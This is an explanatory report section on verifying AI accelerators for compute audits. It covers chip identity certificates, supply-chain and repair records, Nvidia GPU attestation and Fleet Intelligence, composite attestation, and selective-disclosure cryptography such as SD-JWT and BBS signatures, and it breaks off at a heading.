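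The chip can generate its own secrets, which then never leave it. It exports only its public key, and the maker signs a certificate for that key. Alternatively, a secure appliance at the factory can generate the secrets and inject them into the chip along with the certificate. The appliance works much faster than the chip, which is a good reason to use it on a busy production line.

The creator certificate contains an identifier for the device, hashes of its first two firmware stages, and its operating mode. An auditor would want the mode to be "normal", because debugging functions are off in that mode. The certificate's expiry date is in the year 9999, the standard way to indicate that a certificate does not expire.

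A dishonest employee could copy the secrets as they are injected into the chip. The operator could then sell the real accelerator abroad and leave behind a program that passes every audit, because the certificate and the signatures made with the copied key would be valid. To catch this, an inspector can pick an accelerator at random, have the operator disconnect it, and challenge its key again. If a valid response arrives, the key also exists somewhere else. The maker should then withdraw the certificate and investigate every chip that went through the same appliance. Generating the secrets inside the chip would prevent this kind of copying.

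An employee could still get the maker to certify a key that was never inside a chip. An auditor can look for this by comparing production records. Suppose the factory tests 1,000 packages and 960 pass, but the signing authority has issued 975 certificates. Some of the 15 extra certificates may belong to chips that failed after they were certified, and the maker should be able to show those scrapped chips and withdraw their certificates. Any certificate without a matching chip is suspect. To prevent the fraud, the authority could require a test record for each package before signing and have two people approve any exception.

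OpenTitan also allows the chip to sign its own creator certificate. The checker then looks for the certificate in a registry of genuine devices, and the registry's keeper can remove one bad chip without affecting the others. The insider would then target the registry, so its keeper must authenticate everyone who adds an entry. These measures all assume that the maker is honest even if an employee is not. A dishonest maker could falsify both the certificates and the production records.

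### Counterfeit and relabelled boards

A counterfeit board with no genuine chip fails the first challenge because it has no certified key. Relabelling is harder to detect by eye. A seller might put a faster model's label on a slow accelerator to raise the price, while an operator under audit might make a fast accelerator look like a slower one to stay below a limit.

In both cases the label, or the model name that the software displays, disagrees with the maker's certificate for the key. The auditor should rely on the certificate instead of the label. This works only if the maker has certified the model or speed class for that key. If the certificate shows only that the chip is genuine, a relabelled chip would pass.

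Somebody could also move a genuine chip to another board, perhaps one with different links to other chips. The chip's own certificate would still be correct, so it would not reveal the move. To reveal it, the board maker can issue an attribute certificate for the original board that includes a hash of the chip's public key. The chip and its new board would then not match the certified pair. If a repair company has a good reason to move the chip, the board maker can inspect the result and certify the new pair.

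### When a reseller signs nothing

Boyens and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that buys servers from a reseller it has used before. The new servers are 25% slower than the old ones and send unexplained traffic abroad. The reseller investigates and finds counterfeit parts in the servers and in its own warehouse. The reseller did not intend to cheat anyone, but nothing was in place to establish where the parts came from.

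With platform certificates, an auditor would see that the parts list signed by the server maker doesn't match the parts now in the server, and would find no delta certificate from the reseller to explain the difference. The operator should get the reseller to use its records to identify the changes and sign for them, and have someone inspect any part the reseller can't explain.

A harder case is a server that still matches its original parts list but passed through three resellers, none of whom signed anything. The missing signatures may not matter for a rule about speed, since the chips are genuine and the parts are right, but they matter a great deal if the rule requires an eligible first buyer. The only sign of the resales would be that the server maker's customer and the present operator are different companies, with nothing to connect them. Sales records might supply the missing history,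 which can't be recovered from the chip.

The operator could also have the server maker inspect the machine and issue a new certificate. That would give the auditor a reliable starting point for later changes, but it would not recover the missing history. A better remedy is to require a signed delta certificate or transfer record for each sale, so that the next buyer can refuse a server without one.

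### New owners and replaced parts

When an OpenTitan chip changes hands, it generates a new key pair for the owner, called the owner identity, and signs a certificate for it with the creator key. The new owner can add a certificate from its own signing authority. If the operator's accelerators worked this way, the auditor could use the maker's chain to check that a chip is genuine and the operator's certificate to check that the operator claims it. The auditor would still need to compare the certificates with purchase or lease records, in case the chips were borrowed.

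A chip gets a new owner identity when it is sold, but also after certain changes to the software that starts it. The owner therefore has to keep a registry that matches creator certificates to owner certificates, which it also needs in case the maker withdraws a creator certificate. An auditor could ask for a registry entry that explains each new key.

Resale can also leave a chip's origin in doubt. OpenTitan warns that some firmware updates by an owner may invalidate the creator identity and its certificate. Without a registry shared by makers and owners, the next owner has to trust the certificate the seller provides. An auditor would see a certificate that no longer traces to the maker's current records, and should treat the chip's origin as unproven until the maker or a shared registry confirms it.

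Repairs are a more routine problem. If the operator's 20,000 accelerators are in 2,500 eight-chip servers and 5% of them need replacing each year, the operator will make 1,000 replacements a year. Every affected server will fail its next comparison unless somebody updates its certificate.

The NIST pilot tried several ways to update certificates after hardware changes. At first the team replaced the whole certificate of a repaired laptop. Later it used delta certificates, which preserve the original parts list and the order of changes. Intel's system generated new records after the administrator uploaded the new configuration. For Dell servers, a Dell technician recorded the new parts and Dell signed the updated list. Delta certificates suit an auditor best, because a new certificate on its own doesn't show which parts were there before.

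According to Boyens and colleagues, the machine's owner generally issues its delta certificates, which makes sense for a company protecting its own laptops. But in a compute audit, the owner is the operator being audited, and it could use a delta certificate to approve any swap it liked. The auditor could instead require the server maker or an independent repair company to sign. If that is too slow for 1,000 repairs a year, the auditor could accept the operator's signature as long as each new accelerator has a valid certificate from its maker and passes a challenge.

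The removed accelerators need a record too, because their keys and certificates may still work and some of the chips may be repairable. The delta certificate should identify each one, and the repair centre or recycler should sign a receipt for it. Otherwise the operator could report a working accelerator as broken, install a replacement, and keep using the old one at an undeclared site.

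## Collecting signed evidence of a chip's identity and configuration

Certificates from the factory and the sellers describe a chip's past, but to find out what firmware the chip is running today, the auditor needs fresh evidence from the chip itself. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can produce this evidence. Nvidia's own overviews left many details of the process undefined, so outside researchers analysed it on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025).

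Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, altered Nvidia's open-source driver to watch its exchanges with the GPU and extract the certificates and signed reports. The GPU's internal firmware is closed, so for events inside the chip they had to rely partly on Nvidia's patents and talks, which don't always agree. For example, one security processor in the GPU handles attestation according to an Nvidia talk, but another, called SEC2, handles it according to the patents. The team thinks the difference doesn't affect security, since a user has to trust both processors anyway. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence of checks for the later H200.

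### From the fused key to the signed report

During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a secret called the device identity key into fuses in each GPU. A fuse is a tiny connection that can change only once, so nobody can overwrite the key. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can read the key.

The GPU signs its reports with a separate key pair, the attestation key, which it derives at startup from the fused secret and the hashes of certain firmware. It then uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. If that firmware changes, the GPU derives a different attestation key, so new firmware can't sign with the old version's key. An auditor who counted GPUs by their attestation keys could count one GPU twice after an update. Counting by device identity key avoids this problem because that key doesn't change with the firmware.

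A verifier checks a GPU in six steps:

1. It collects five certificates. The attestation and device identity certificates come from the GPU. The provisioner, model and root certificates come from Nvidia's driver on the server.
2. It replaces the root certificate with a copy it already holds, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
3. It checks the signatures up to the root and asks an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
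4. It obtains the report, which the GPU signs with its attestation key. The report contains the verifier's nonce, 64 measurement records, and a block of data identifying the driver and the VBIOS, which is firmware stored on the GPU's board. Each record holds a format, a size and a hash.
5. It downloads two reference integrity manifests from Nvidia, one for that driver version and one for that VBIOS version. A manifest is a signed list of accepted hashes with its own certificate chain, which the verifier also checks.
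6. It compares the hashes in the report with the accepted ones. A single mismatch means that the GPU isn't in the expected state.

The table shows what the verifier gains from each part of this process and whether that part would let it recognise the same GPU again.

| Part of the check | What the verifier learns | Does it identify the individual GPU? |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity certificate | The GPU is a genuine Nvidia product | Yes, permanently |
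| Attestation certificate | The signing key belongs to that GPU and its start-up firmware | Yes, until that firmware changes |
| Provisioner, model and root certificates | Nvidia vouches for the device identity certificate | No, many GPUs share them |
| Revocation check | Whether Nvidia has withdrawn a certificate | Yes, because the verifier asks about that GPU's certificate |
| Signature and nonce on the report | This GPU answered this challenge | Yes, through the attestation key |
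| 64 measurement records | Hashes of firmware and settings | Usually not, since GPUs with the same set-up should match |
| Reference manifests | Whether Nvidia accepts those hashes | No, they are specific to a driver or VBIOS version |

The revocation check could also reveal to Nvidia which GPUs an auditor is checking, even if the auditor runs the verifier itself, because the request normally includes the certificate's serial number. The verifier could avoid this by downloading a complete list of revoked certificates and searching it locally.

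### What the verifier passes on

The auditor in the example might hope to receive only a pass or fail for each accelerator, without the evidence behind it. Nvidia's standard result contains much more. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, it includes:

- the overall result, and the result of each check on certificates, signatures, nonce and hashes;
- the exact driver and VBIOS versions;
- the hardware model;
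- whether secure boot is on, which means that the GPU accepts only signed firmware at start-up;
- whether the debugging functions are on;
- a unique identifier for the GPU.

Intel (2026) published a sample result for two GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Each GPU has its own 48-digit identifier, and both use driver 590.48.01. Such results for 20,000 accelerators would together form the list that the operator wants to withhold.

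The hardware model in Intel's sample is "GB100", which is Nvidia's name for a silicon design, not for a product such as the B200. Products with different speeds can share a design, as the H20 and H100 reportedly do. If both report the same hardware model, an auditor can't use this field to enforce a TPP limit. The auditor would need the maker to certify the GPU's speed, or a reference value for the settings that determine how fast the GPU can run.

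Nvidia's definitions can also be out of date. According to the documentation, one check confirms that a GPU belongs to the Ampere or Hopper generation, yet the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample pass it. An auditor should therefore test the verifier on known GPUs before writing rules based on its output.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence automates these checks across an operator's machines. It became generally available in May 2026, and Nvidia has since made it a condition of some sales. Nvidia designed it mainly as a monitoring service to help operators find overheated, faulty or underused GPUs, but it also performs attestation.

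The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each GPU server. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, each GPU server typically runs one copy, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*. The operator then enrols the agent with a token from NVIDIA. As NVIDIA's *Usage* explains, the agent exchanges the token for credentials and stores the addresses it will use to send data and request nonces.

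For each attestation, the agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with the reference manifests and returns a pass or fail result to Fleet Intelligence, which displays it in the operator's inventory. The checks run daily or on demand, and the operator can download a report of the results.

Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so an operator can see what it collects but could also run an altered copy. An altered agent couldn't make a failing GPU pass, because it can't forge the GPU's signature, but it could falsify anything the GPU doesn't sign. For example, the operator's agent supplies the "compute zone", which Nvidia uses to group machines in the inventory. If the inventory lists 12,000 GPUs under one site, an auditor has only the operator's claim that they are there.

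The operator can also remove a machine from the service with one command, and the agent then stops sending data. An auditor who looked only for failed checks would miss the removal, so the auditor needs to compare each day's results with the previous inventory and ask about every missing GPU. Even then, a daily check leaves almost 24 hours in which the operator could change a GPU's firmware and change it back.

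Fleet Intelligence collects more than an auditor needs, including power use, temperature, utilisation, errors and details of the host machine. The auditor could instead ask the operator to use Nvidia's attestation software without the monitoring service. Nvidia's *GPU Evidence Verification* documents a local verifier, which checks evidence on the user's own machine, as an alternative to the remote one. If the auditor chose the nonces and ran the local verifier, the auditor wouldn't have to rely on a summary in the operator's account, though the verifier would still need Nvidia's manifests and revocation data.

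### Which GPUs can take part

Support for attestation depends on the GPU's generation and whether it is in confidential-computing mode. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* limits attestation through Fleet Intelligence to Blackwell and newer GPUs on machines that are not in this mode. Intel's service instead attests GPUs that are in confidential-computing mode, normally together with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts to keep out the server's owner.

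| Generation | Monitoring by Fleet Intelligence | Attestation by Fleet Intelligence | Attestation by Intel's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere, such as the A100 | The agent's installation check accepts it, but the launch announcement omits it | No | Not listed |
| Hopper, such as the H100 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blackwell, such as the B200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

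If the operator's 20,000 accelerators were all H100s, Fleet Intelligence could list them and report their temperatures but couldn't attest any of them. The operator could instead use the process that Gu and colleagues documented, which they tested in confidential-computing mode.

Confidential computing can slow the GPU down. When Schambach and colleagues ran a small language model on one H200, the mode added a throughput overhead of 35% to 63%, with the smallest effect when the GPU handled many requests at once. Large training jobs may behave differently. An operator with 20,000 accelerators would want to know the slowdown before agreeing to keep the mode on all year.

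The operator could turn the mode on for an audit and off afterwards. Gu and colleagues found that a change of mode takes effect only after the GPU resets, so the attestation would describe a state that the GPU leaves as soon as the audit ends. It would still help prove that the GPU is genuine, but would be poor evidence of its usual configuration.

It may be better to attest some GPUs outside confidential-computing mode. NVIDIA notes that marking a GPU as "ready" to accept work after attestation is necessary only in that mode, so the attestation software can presumably check some GPUs outside it. The auditor would have to test whether the operator's H100s are among them.

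### Joining the evidence for a whole server

The processors, network cards and GPU switches in a server run their own firmware, so an accelerator can pass every check while a compromised network card next to it copies data elsewhere.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) gives these parts a common way to answer a challenge. Software on the server requests a part's certificates, sends it a nonce, and receives signed measurements. Nvidia's GPUs already use SPDM. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends it to the NVLink6 switch, three generations of ConnectX network cards, and the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. Nvidia also publishes reference values for these devices, so other organisations can build their own verifiers.

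An auditor also needs reference values for the host machine. Nvidia's *TPM Reference Measurements* lists them for Nvidia's own systems, but covers only values that stay the same across machines and configurations. To check the others, the auditor has to get the expected values elsewhere, perhaps by recording them when an inspector first approves the server.

Composite attestation combines evidence from several parts into one result. Intel's service does this for a confidential virtual machine and up to eight Nvidia GPUs. Software on the server collects signed evidence from the processor and each GPU and sends it to Intel. Intel checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's remote service. Nvidia returns a signed result, which Intel verifies and includes in a larger result that Intel signs.

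The operator in the example would need 2,500 such requests to cover 20,000 accelerators. Each request depends on both Intel's and Nvidia's services. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's returns no result, and a long delay can make the nonce expire. Intel's customers can avoid calling Nvidia's verification service by using a local GPU verifier, but the verifier still fetches the reference manifests and revocation data from Nvidia.

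Both companies' results draw on the Entity Attestation Token, a common format for signed claims about a device that the IETF standardised as RFC 9711 in 2025. The format has standard fields for the device's unique identifier and model, a nonce, and other claims. One token can also contain separate sets of claims for the parts of a larger machine, so a server's token could hold one set for the processor and one for each of its eight GPUs.

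The format doesn't determine which claims a verifier must include or what counts as a pass, so users need a profile, a more detailed agreement about the contents. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) is a draft profile for confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Employees of Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia wrote it. The May 2026 version was a working document due to expire on 22 November 2026, not an adopted standard.

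The draft includes an optional field for whether all the parts are "provably bound to each other", which can be true, false or unknown. This matters because a list of valid results doesn't show that the parts belong to one machine. The processor and a GPU could answer the same nonce from different buildings if software passed it between them. Intel's architecture allows the GPU to be in a remote server, as long as its driver runs there too. An auditor who needs to know what is inside one particular server should accept only "true" in this field and find out how the verifier established it.

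### Mixed and scattered machines

Kostal and colleagues assume that the virtual machine keeps the same processor and GPUs throughout its life, and that any attempt to add a GPU while it is running is blocked. They also assume that GPUs don't share the customer's secrets with each other over NVLink. These assumptions are a safe starting point for releasing a decryption key to a single machine, which is the draft's main purpose, but they poorly describe a training cluster, where GPUs constantly exchange data over NVLink.

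Intel's service also limits each request to eight GPUs. Nvidia sells racks with 72 GPUs joined by NVLink, so an auditor would need nine requests for each rack, and nine valid results wouldn't prove that the 72 GPUs share a rack. Nvidia's GPU claims include an optional field with unique identifiers for the connections between GPUs and NVLink switches. An auditor might be able to reconstruct part of the layout by matching these identifiers with evidence from the switches.

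Mixed hardware causes more basic problems. One version of Intel's client software returns an error if any Nvidia GPU in the server is unsupported, so one old GPU could prevent seven newer ones from being attested together. A cluster with accelerators from several makers may need a separate verifier for each. The auditor would then have to decide whether the verifiers are equally strict. A shared token format makes their results easier to read but doesn't show how strict each verifier is.

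Composite attestation offers little help once machines are in different buildings. Each server can produce a sound result about its own parts, but those results don't establish whether 2,500 servers form one cluster or fifty. The results also go out of date at different times, because a repair or firmware update can make one server's latest token outdated without affecting another's. The auditor can ask for all the evidence within a short period, such as one hour, to make it harder for the operator to move GPUs between servers during the count.

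### Accelerators from other makers

An auditor can't apply Nvidia's certificates or manifests to an AMD Instinct, Google TPU, Amazon Trainium or Huawei Ascend accelerator. Each maker has to provide its own keys, certificates and reference values, and an auditor may wrongly assume that a maker has done so because a well-known name appears elsewhere in the system.

AMD's SEV-SNP technology, for example, attests confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. Gu and colleagues used such processors in their H100 server, where AMD's signature covers the processor and the virtual machine. That signature provides no evidence about an AMD accelerator in another server.

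Google Cloud accepts attestation evidence from Nvidia GPUs and the switches between them, for both single GPUs and groups. A customer who rents an Nvidia GPU from Google may be able to attest it, but that doesn't mean Google's own TPUs can be attested through the same interface.

Google and Amazon also run many of their own accelerators in their own data centres. The Trusted Computing Group points out that customers gain some protection from collusion when the chip's maker and the cloud operator are separate companies. An audit of TPUs that Google operates lacks that protection. AMD and Huawei accelerators in a customer's data centre are at least made by a different company from the operator.

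Researchers have also designed confidential computing for Graphcore's AI processors and for the neural processing units in other devices, so nothing about the technique is unique to Nvidia. To compare one maker's system with another's, an auditor could ask each of them:

- whether every accelerator has its own key, and which parts of the chip can read it;
- whether the measurements include the settings that limit the accelerator's speed;
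- whether attestation works in the mode that customers normally use;
- whether an independent body can run the verifier and review the reference values;
- whether the result always includes a permanent identifier.

The answers for Nvidia's B200 are mostly encouraging. Each chip has its own key, Fleet Intelligence can attest it in ordinary mode, and parties other than Nvidia can run a verifier. The drawbacks are that the standard result identifies the GPU and that anyone running a verifier still depends on Nvidia for the reference values.

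### When a pass or fail misleads

A matching hash identifies a GPU's firmware but doesn't rule out flaws in it. Gu and colleagues studied an H100 running Nvidia's software and found that the software encrypted the contents of commands between the driver and the GPU but left much of the surrounding information unencrypted. Someone who controlled the host machine could use this information to follow the GPU's activity, and could possibly reorder, repeat or drop commands. A GPU with this weakness can still pass attestation, because Nvidia's reference values describe the software as released, including any flaws.

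A pass may also cover less software than the auditor expects. On Nvidia's developer forum, a user compiled and loaded an altered version of Nvidia's kernel driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU, and was surprised that the check still passed. The explanation in the thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, is that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. Other measurements cover the VBIOS and fuses, but nothing in the GPU's report covers the kernel driver itself. To check the driver, the auditor needs evidence from the processor about the software on the host, which GPU-only attestation can't provide.

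The verifier's policy matters as much as the measurements. The draft by Kostal and colleagues contains an invented sample result in which the machine passes overall, although the processor's security status is "OutOfDate" and two security advisories apply to it. The GPU passes too, even though the verifier found no reference values for its fuses or for some of its firmware. This might be good enough for a customer who only wants to run a chatbot. An auditor enforcing a speed limit should be stricter and require the policy to treat a missing reference value for the fuses as a failure, because makers can use fuses to disable parts of a chip.

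Even a strict pass would not tell the auditor who owns a GPU or what job it is running, because Nvidia's claims cover neither. The operator's 20,000 accelerators would give the same results whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions. The auditor would still need sale or lease records to establish ownership, and evidence about the job has to come from software on the host. In the system that Schambach and colleagues built, a component of the operating system hashes the running AI application and signs the result, after the virtual machine and GPU have passed their own checks.

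A genuine GPU can also fail attestation. Some H100-generation GPUs develop memory faults, which Nvidia can repair by permanently switching off the faulty channels with fuses. The repaired GPUs still work normally, but Nvidia warned that they could fail attestation with certain older drivers because the repair changes the hardware measurements. Updating the driver to version 550.127.05 or later fixes the problem.

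If 1% of the operator's accelerators had such repairs and ran an old driver, the auditor could see 200 failures even if the operator had not cheated. The Trusted Computing Group warns that in large AI systems, which need almost every part to work, one wrong attestation result can lead to hardware worth millions being condemned. The auditor should therefore let the operator update the software and repeat a failed test before drawing conclusions.

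The auditor should also ask which measurements failed to match. A mismatch in the memory fuses after a documented repair is much less worrying than one in the start-up firmware. The first version of Nvidia's remote verifier result included the numbers and values of the mismatched records. The claims Nvidia lists for versions 2.0 and 3.0 omit them, so the auditor may have to compare the original report with the manifests to find the mismatches.

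## Showing an auditor some facts and withholding the rest

An operator could satisfy almost any auditor by handing over all its certificates and evidence. To hand over less, it needs a method that hides some facts and still lets the auditor check the others. Deleting lines from a certificate doesn't work, because the maker's signature covers the whole file and won't verify if anything is missing.

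Most such methods come from work on people's identity documents. The European Union's planned digital identity wallet, a phone app, is meant to let people prove facts such as being over 16 without showing everything else on their documents. Proving some of the facts on an accelerator's certificate without showing the rest is much the same problem. The table shows an invented certificate for a chip as fast as an H20, one of the operator's 20,000 chips. The auditor enforces a TPP limit of 4,800 and a list of accepted packaging companies.

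| Field | Certified value | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 1650824013377 | Nothing |
| Model | M-20 | Nothing |
| TPP | 2,368 | Whether it is below 4,800 |
| Packaging company | Company P | Whether it is on the list |
| First buyer | Company F | Nothing |
| Public key | The chip's key | Proof that the chip holds the private key |

### Letting an intermediary see everything

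The simplest method is to use an intermediary that both sides trust. The operator sends the intermediary the certificate and fresh evidence from the chip. The intermediary checks them and sends the auditor a signed statement that the TPP is below 4,800 and the packaging company is on the list. The auditor checks only the intermediary's signature.

Nvidia and Intel already run services that check attestation evidence from GPUs and sign the result. An intermediary could take that result, remove the GPU's identifier and firmware versions, and sign what remains. This approach needs no new cryptography and works with any accelerator that supports attestation.

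The operator has to trust the intermediary with its secrets. If the maker runs the service, it learns which chips the operator has, what firmware they run and how quickly the operator updates it. The maker may already know who first bought each chip, but it would also learn from the checks where resold chips went. An independent laboratory that runs its own verifier and downloads the full list of revoked certificates would keep most of this from the maker.

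The auditor never sees the evidence, so it has to trust the intermediary too. It can reduce the risk by having a second laboratory repeat some of the checks. If the first laboratory falsely passed 200 of the 20,000 accelerators, and the second tested 300 at random, the chance that the second would miss all the false passes would be about 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 5%. The first laboratory can give each chip a random reference number, so that the auditor can ask for another test of chip 7,311 without learning its serial number. The laboratory must guard the list that matches reference numbers to serial numbers, since a leak would expose the whole fleet.

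### Hiding fields behind salted hashes

An operator can show an auditor only the facts the auditor needs, without an intermediary, if the issuer puts each fact in its own certificate. ETSI's *Selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs applied to Electronic Attestation of Attributes* (2025), a feasibility study from a European standards body, includes this approach. The approach soon becomes unwieldy, because six facts about each of 20,000 chips would take 120,000 certificates.

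Salted hashes let the issuer put all the facts in one certificate. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, set out a standard way to do this, which the IETF published in November 2025. A JSON Web Token is a small signed text file that websites often use for logins, and the version with hidden fields is called SD-JWT. For the example chip it would work like this:

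1. For each field, the maker generates a random number, called a salt, and hashes the salt, the field's name and its value together.
2. The maker puts these hashes in the certificate instead of the fields, adds the chip's public key, and signs the certificate.
3. The operator receives the certificate and all the salts, names and values.
4. For an audit, the operator sends the certificate, plus the salt, name and value of each field it wants to show.
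5. The auditor checks the maker's signature, hashes each field it received, and confirms that the hash is in the certificate.
6. The chip signs a message that contains the auditor's nonce, the auditor's name and a hash of what the operator sent.

The standard makes the last step optional, but a compute auditor should insist on it, because otherwise the operator could keep showing the certificates of chips it had sold. Fett and colleagues warn that the checker must decide beforehand whether to require this signature, because a cheat could leave it out. The scheme might still work with an accelerator that signs only its own report format. The operator could hash the three items together and give the chip the result as its nonce, and the auditor could repeat the calculation.

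The salt is there to prevent guessing. Suppose the maker hashed the 13-digit serial number without one. There are 10<sup>13</sup> possible numbers, and an auditor with a computer that calculates ten billion hashes a second could try them all:

10<sup>13</sup> ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> = 1,000 seconds

That is about 17 minutes. The packaging company would be even easier to guess, since there may be only a few dozen candidates. Fett and colleagues recommend a random salt of at least 128 bits, which has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values and would take around 10<sup>21</sup> years to guess at the same speed if every value were tried. Each field also needs its own salt. If the maker used one salt for the whole certificate, the auditor would learn it from the first field the operator showed and could then guess the serial number in 17 minutes.

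The hashes hide the fields' names as well as their values, but the auditor can still count the hashes. If every resale added a field, the auditor could tell from the count how many owners the chip has had. The standard therefore lets the issuer add decoy hashes that don't correspond to any field.

With a plain salted hash, the operator can reveal the chip's TPP of 2,368 or hide it, but can't prove only that it is below the limit of 4,800 unless the maker certified that as a separate field. The maker would then have to issue a new certificate whenever the limit changed.

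A chain of hashes gets around this. The ETSI study covers HashWires, a method that builds on the idea. In the simplest kind of chain, the maker subtracts the TPP from an agreed maximum, say 20,000, which leaves 17,632. It hashes a random secret 17,632 times in a row and certifies only the last hash. To prove that the TPP is below 4,800, the operator hashes the secret 2,431 times and gives the auditor the result. The auditor hashes that another 15,201 times and arrives at the certified hash. A chip with a TPP of 5,000 would have a chain of only 15,000 hashes, so its operator couldn't supply a value 15,201 steps from the end.

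Selective disclosure also lets the operator hide unfavourable facts. For example, if the certificate has a field stating that the chip's disabled units can be re-enabled, the operator could show the TPP and withhold that field. The auditor therefore has to list the fields it requires and treat a missing one as a failure. It should also specify who must have signed them and check that the certificate is still current, or the operator could keep showing an old certificate after the maker had issued a less favourable correction. Fett and colleagues forbid issuers from letting holders hide anything needed to judge whether a certificate is valid, such as its expiry date, but still tell checkers to confirm that these fields are present.

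### Why two showings still match

Suppose a customs inspector asks which company packaged an operator's chips, and an export-control auditor later asks for their TPP. The operator shows each of them only the requested field, but each chip's maker signature, list of hashes and public key are the same in both files. If the inspector and auditor compare files, they can match every chip and combine what they know. If the operator sells a chip, they can recognise it at the new owner's site. The maker can identify each chip from either file because it knows which certificate it issued for each serial number.

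Fett and colleagues acknowledge that this happens even if the holder discloses no fields. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (Babel and Sedlmeir, 2023) describes the signature's value as a kind of "super cookie", after the files websites use to track visitors.

Issuers usually work around this by supplying a batch of certificates containing the same facts, so the holder can use a new one each time. Each certificate needs new salts and a new key, and the issuer has to round or randomise the dates, since an issue time recorded to the second could identify the chip. Europe's identity wallet initially relies on such single-use certificates. For monthly audits over five years, the operator would need 60 certificates and 60 keys for each accelerator, or 1.2 million of each for the fleet.

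Batches stop two auditors from matching their files, but they don't help against the issuer, which knows which certificates belong to which chip. An auditor might pass its files to the issuer voluntarily or under legal pressure. In a compute audit, the auditor and the issuer could also be the same body. If a country's inspectorate signs the import approvals and later carries out the audits, it can recognise every chip it approved.

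These weaknesses may be tolerable if the operator mainly wants to hide its customers and suppliers. Salted hashes are also easy to add to existing formats. *SPICE SD-CWT* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to compact binary tokens, one of the two main encodings of the Entity Attestation Token. A verifier could therefore sign a GPU's attestation result with every field hashed, and the operator could show that the GPU passed without revealing its identifier. The verifier would sign a new result for each audit, so the signature would not link one audit to the next.

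### Proving that you know a number

To avoid being recognised by the maker's signature, the operator has to prove it has one without showing it. This requires a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

A short protocol named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows how this is possible. It uses points on an elliptic curve, which anyone can add together or multiply by a whole number. Going backwards is infeasible: given a point *K* and the result *Z* = *zK*, nobody can work out a large *z*. Someone who knows *z* can prove it in four steps:

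1. The prover picks a random number *r* and sends the point *R* = *rK*.
2. The checker replies with a random number *c*.
3. The prover sends *s* = *cz* + *r*.
4. The checker confirms that *sK* = *cZ* + *R*.

With toy numbers, if *z* is 7, *r* is 20 and *c* is 3, then *s* is 41. The checker calculates 41*K* and 3 × 7*K* + 20*K*, and they match. It doesn't learn *z*, because the product *cz* is masked by *r*, which it doesn't know. To pass, a prover who didn't know *z* would have to guess *c* before sending *R*. Anyone able to answer two different values of *c* for the same *R* could calculate *z* from the difference between the answers, so they must already know it.

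*Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) distinguishes two ways to build certificates on such proofs. The issuer can use a special signature that makes the proofs efficient, or it can keep an ordinary signature, in which case the holder does more work, using a general-purpose proof system.

### BBS signatures

BBS, named after its inventors Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, is the leading special-purpose signature scheme. The maker signs a list of fields together, and the operator can later prove it has a valid signature while showing only some of the fields.

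Friedrichs, Harding and colleagues, in *Device-Bound Anonymous Credentials With(out) Trusted Hardware*, set out the signing formula. The maker turns each field into a number, *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub> and so on. It multiplies each number by a public point reserved for that field and adds the results to a fixed point *G*:

*C* = *G* + *m*<sub>1</sub>*H*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>*H*<sub>2</sub> + …

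It then picks a random number *e* and uses its secret key *x* to calculate:

*A* = *C* ÷ (*x* + *e*)

Only someone who knows *x* can do this division. The signature consists of *A* and *e*. Showing *A* would identify the certificate, so for each audit the operator picks a new random number *r* and sends two disguised points:

*A*′ = *rA* and *B*′ = *rC* − *eA*′

If the signature is valid, *B*′ equals *xA*′. The auditor can check this with the maker's public key and a pairing, a calculation that compares two multiplications without revealing the multiplier. The operator also proves, with a method similar to Schnorr's, that it built *B*′ from numbers it knows and the fields it is showing. It picks a different *r* each time, so *A*′ and *B*′ also change.

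The IRTF, the research counterpart of the IETF, is preparing a specification of BBS. According to its draft, the proof reveals nothing about the hidden fields or the signature. IETF's *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2024), an earlier version, lists unlinkable proofs among the scheme's main properties, so neither the maker nor two auditors working together could link the example chip's showings from the proofs alone. Even a faster computer in 2050 shouldn't be able to extract the serial number from a proof recorded today, because the secrecy doesn't depend on limits to anyone's computing power.

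The basic scheme can only show or hide a field, but an extension can prove that a hidden number is within a limit. A draft by Kalos lets the operator supply a commitment, which hides a number from the auditor and prevents the operator from changing it. The BBS proof establishes that this number is the certified TPP, and an additional proof shows that it is small enough. One common way is to subtract the TPP from 4,799 and prove that the result fits into 13 binary digits. For the example chip the result is 2,431, which fits. For a chip with a TPP of 5,000 it would be −201, which this arithmetic turns into a number of about 77 decimal digits, far too large to fit. The maker wouldn't have to know the limit when it signed the certificate.

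BBS adds only a few milliseconds and a negligible amount of data to a showing. The bigger drawback is that makers would have to issue new certificates, because they sign their current ones with other schemes. The BBS specification was also still a draft, at revision 10, in mid-2026.

### Facts that identify a chip anyway

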